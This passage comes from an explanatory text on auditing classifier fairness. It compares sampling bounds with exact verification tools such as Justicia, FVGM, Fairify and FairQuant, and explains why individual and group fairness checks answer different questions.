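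A method that computes exactly can still give an approximate answer. For linear models, Justicia and FVGM divide continuous features into ranges and round the weights to whole numbers, so they check an approximation of the model. They also estimate the feature probabilities from a sample of records. The error bound that Ghosh and colleagues prove for Justicia therefore holds only with probability 1 − δ, like any other guarantee from a sample.

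### What a clean sample cannot rule out

Exhaustive methods remove the failure probability δ, but for group rates this is only a small advantage. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a mistake in the population model or the auditor's code is far more likely than an unlucky sample. Exhaustive methods have a much larger advantage when the auditor wants to know whether the model would ever treat two people differently because of their group.

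*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) defines a violation as a pair of possible people who differ in a protected attribute, match in everything else, and get different decisions. An auditor can look for such pairs by sampling applicants, changing the protected attribute in each record, and running the model on both versions.

Suppose the decision depends on the group for a share r of applicants. The probability that n random applicants show no violation is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence satisfies

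(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. After 1,000 clean pairs, the auditor can conclude only that at most 0.3% of applicants are affected. For a lender with ten million applicants a year, that could be 30,000 people. To show that the share is at most one in a million, the auditor needs 3 million clean pairs.

Unlike most fixed-sample bounds, this one remains valid if the auditor checks after every pair. A run that is clean after n pairs was also clean at every earlier point, so checking repeatedly does not increase the chance of error.

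If violations are rare enough, finding one by sampling takes more model runs than checking every input. Suppose there are N equally likely inputs and the model violates the fairness criterion on one of them. An auditor who draws inputs at random with replacement needs about 3N draws for a 95% chance of finding it, whereas checking each input once takes N runs and is certain to find it.

Group and individual fairness differ in this way because they are different kinds of problem. Bastani and colleagues compare robustness to an optimisation problem and group fairness to a counting problem. Counting is generally harder than optimisation to do exactly, but a sample gives a good approximation of a count. Strict individual fairness is closer to robustness because a single pair of similar people whom the model treats differently is enough to violate it. A solver can use the model's structure to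 search for such a pair, while a random sample finds one only by chance.

### Solvers for individual fairness

Fairify searches for a discriminatory pair in a trained neural network. It gives an SMT solver two copies of the network and these constraints:

- The two inputs have the same values for all unprotected attributes.
- They differ in the protected attributes.
- The two outputs are different decisions.

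If the solver finds values that satisfy all of these, they are a concrete example of discrimination. If it proves that no such values exist, the network is fair to every possible pair. If time runs out, the result is "unknown".

The network's activation functions make the search hard. Fairify handles fully connected networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero when their weighted input is negative and otherwise output that input unchanged. The solver may have to check both cases for each neuron, which gives 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons. Fifty neurons give more than 10¹⁵ combinations, and the problem contains two copies of the network.

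Fairify reduces this number by dividing the input space into smaller parts. Suppose a neuron computes income − 3 · debt − 1, where both features range from 0 to 2. The neuron can be active for people with high incomes, but it is never active in the part where income is at most 1, so Fairify can delete it there without changing any decision. Fairify finds many of these inactive neurons with interval arithmetic and checks others with the solver. The network is fair only if every part is fair, so one discriminatory pair in any part shows that the network is unfair.

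If this is still too slow, Fairify can delete neurons that were almost always inactive in a simulation. Deleting them may change some decisions, so the proof applies only to the smaller network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that the developer deploy that network instead of the original.

Fairify was tested on 25 small networks that make predictions from tables of personal data. The networks came from earlier research and from Kaggle, a site where people share models and data. An SMT solver alone could not settle the fairness of these networks in days, while Fairify settled most of its queries within an hour. VeriFair took about ten minutes on a network with millions of parameters, but it checked fairness on average.

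*FairQuant* (2024) also covers a network's entire input domain. It calculates ranges guaranteed to contain the network's outputs, rather than solving for exact values. If these ranges are too wide to decide whether a part of the domain is fair, it divides that part further. It reports the percentages of inputs certified as fair and shown to be unfair, so even an unfinished search gives useful results. In tests on networks trained on four datasets, it was faster and more accurate than earlier tools.

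These percentages measure the share of possible inputs that are unfair. If 1% of the input domain is unfair, the affected records might belong to 20% of applicants or to nobody. Fairify has a similar limitation, since the pair it finds could include a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. To find out how many people are affected, an auditor has to weight the inputs by how common they are, which turns the search back into a counting problem.

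Other recent work tries to make models fair instead of only checking them. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out that verification does not improve a model, and it trains neural networks with certified individual fairness. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is about repairing unfair networks.

### What a proof of individual fairness leaves out

A proof that no discriminatory pair exists gives little information about each group's approval rate. The insurance tree does not use age as an input, so changing the age in a record never changes the decision. It therefore satisfies Fairify's basic definition, yet it approves 72% of younger people and 19% of older ones.

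The reverse can also happen. Suppose a lender refuses 100 qualified members of group A and 100 of group B, each because of their group. If the groups are the same size, these refusals cancel out in the fairness gap. Biswas and Rajan give this as a reason to prefer individual fairness, but the insurance tree shows that neither definition can replace the other.

Fairify can also check a stricter definition that allows small differences in unprotected attributes, so two applicants might count as similar if their ages differ by up to five years. This catches some cases that the basic definition misses, but it can also classify a reasonable model as unfair. Suppose a lender ignores group membership and approves everyone with a credit score of at least 500. If scores may differ by one point, an applicant from group A with a score of 499 and an applicant from group B with a score of 500 form a violation.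 Any model with a credit score cut-off would fail in the same way.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by limiting the check to a chosen set of inputs, such as people in sales with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. Biswas and Rajan call this targeted fairness. It also makes the check easier to solve because there are fewer inputs to cover.

### Which method suits which question

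The choice of method depends on what the auditor wants to know and how much of the model the auditor can see. FairSquare, Justicia, FVGM and Fairify all need the model's rules or weights, so an outside auditor with only black-box access cannot use them. That auditor can instead run the model on every case in a pool or on a sample.

| Question | Suitable method | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| What is the exact gap in this pool? | Run every case | Outputs |
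| What is the gap in a large population? | Sampling | Outputs |
| What is the gap of a small tree or linear model in a known population? | FairSquare, Justicia or FVGM | Rules or weights |
| Does any pair of people exist whom the model treats differently because of their group? | Fairify or FairQuant, for small networks | Weights |
| How many applicants does such treatment affect? | Sampling, with the group changed in each record | Outputs |

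If the true gap may be very close to the tolerance, an exact method is worth trying even when it is slow. FVGM's running time does not depend on the margin between the gap and the tolerance, so a small linear model takes no longer to check when that margin is tiny.

The methods also work well together. If Fairify finds a discriminatory pair in the lender's model, the auditor has proof of a violation but does not know how common such violations are. The auditor can then draw 1,000 real applicants and change the group in each record. If 100 decisions change, the problem affects roughly one applicant in ten. If none change, it probably affects fewer than three in a thousand, but Fairify's example still shows that it exists.
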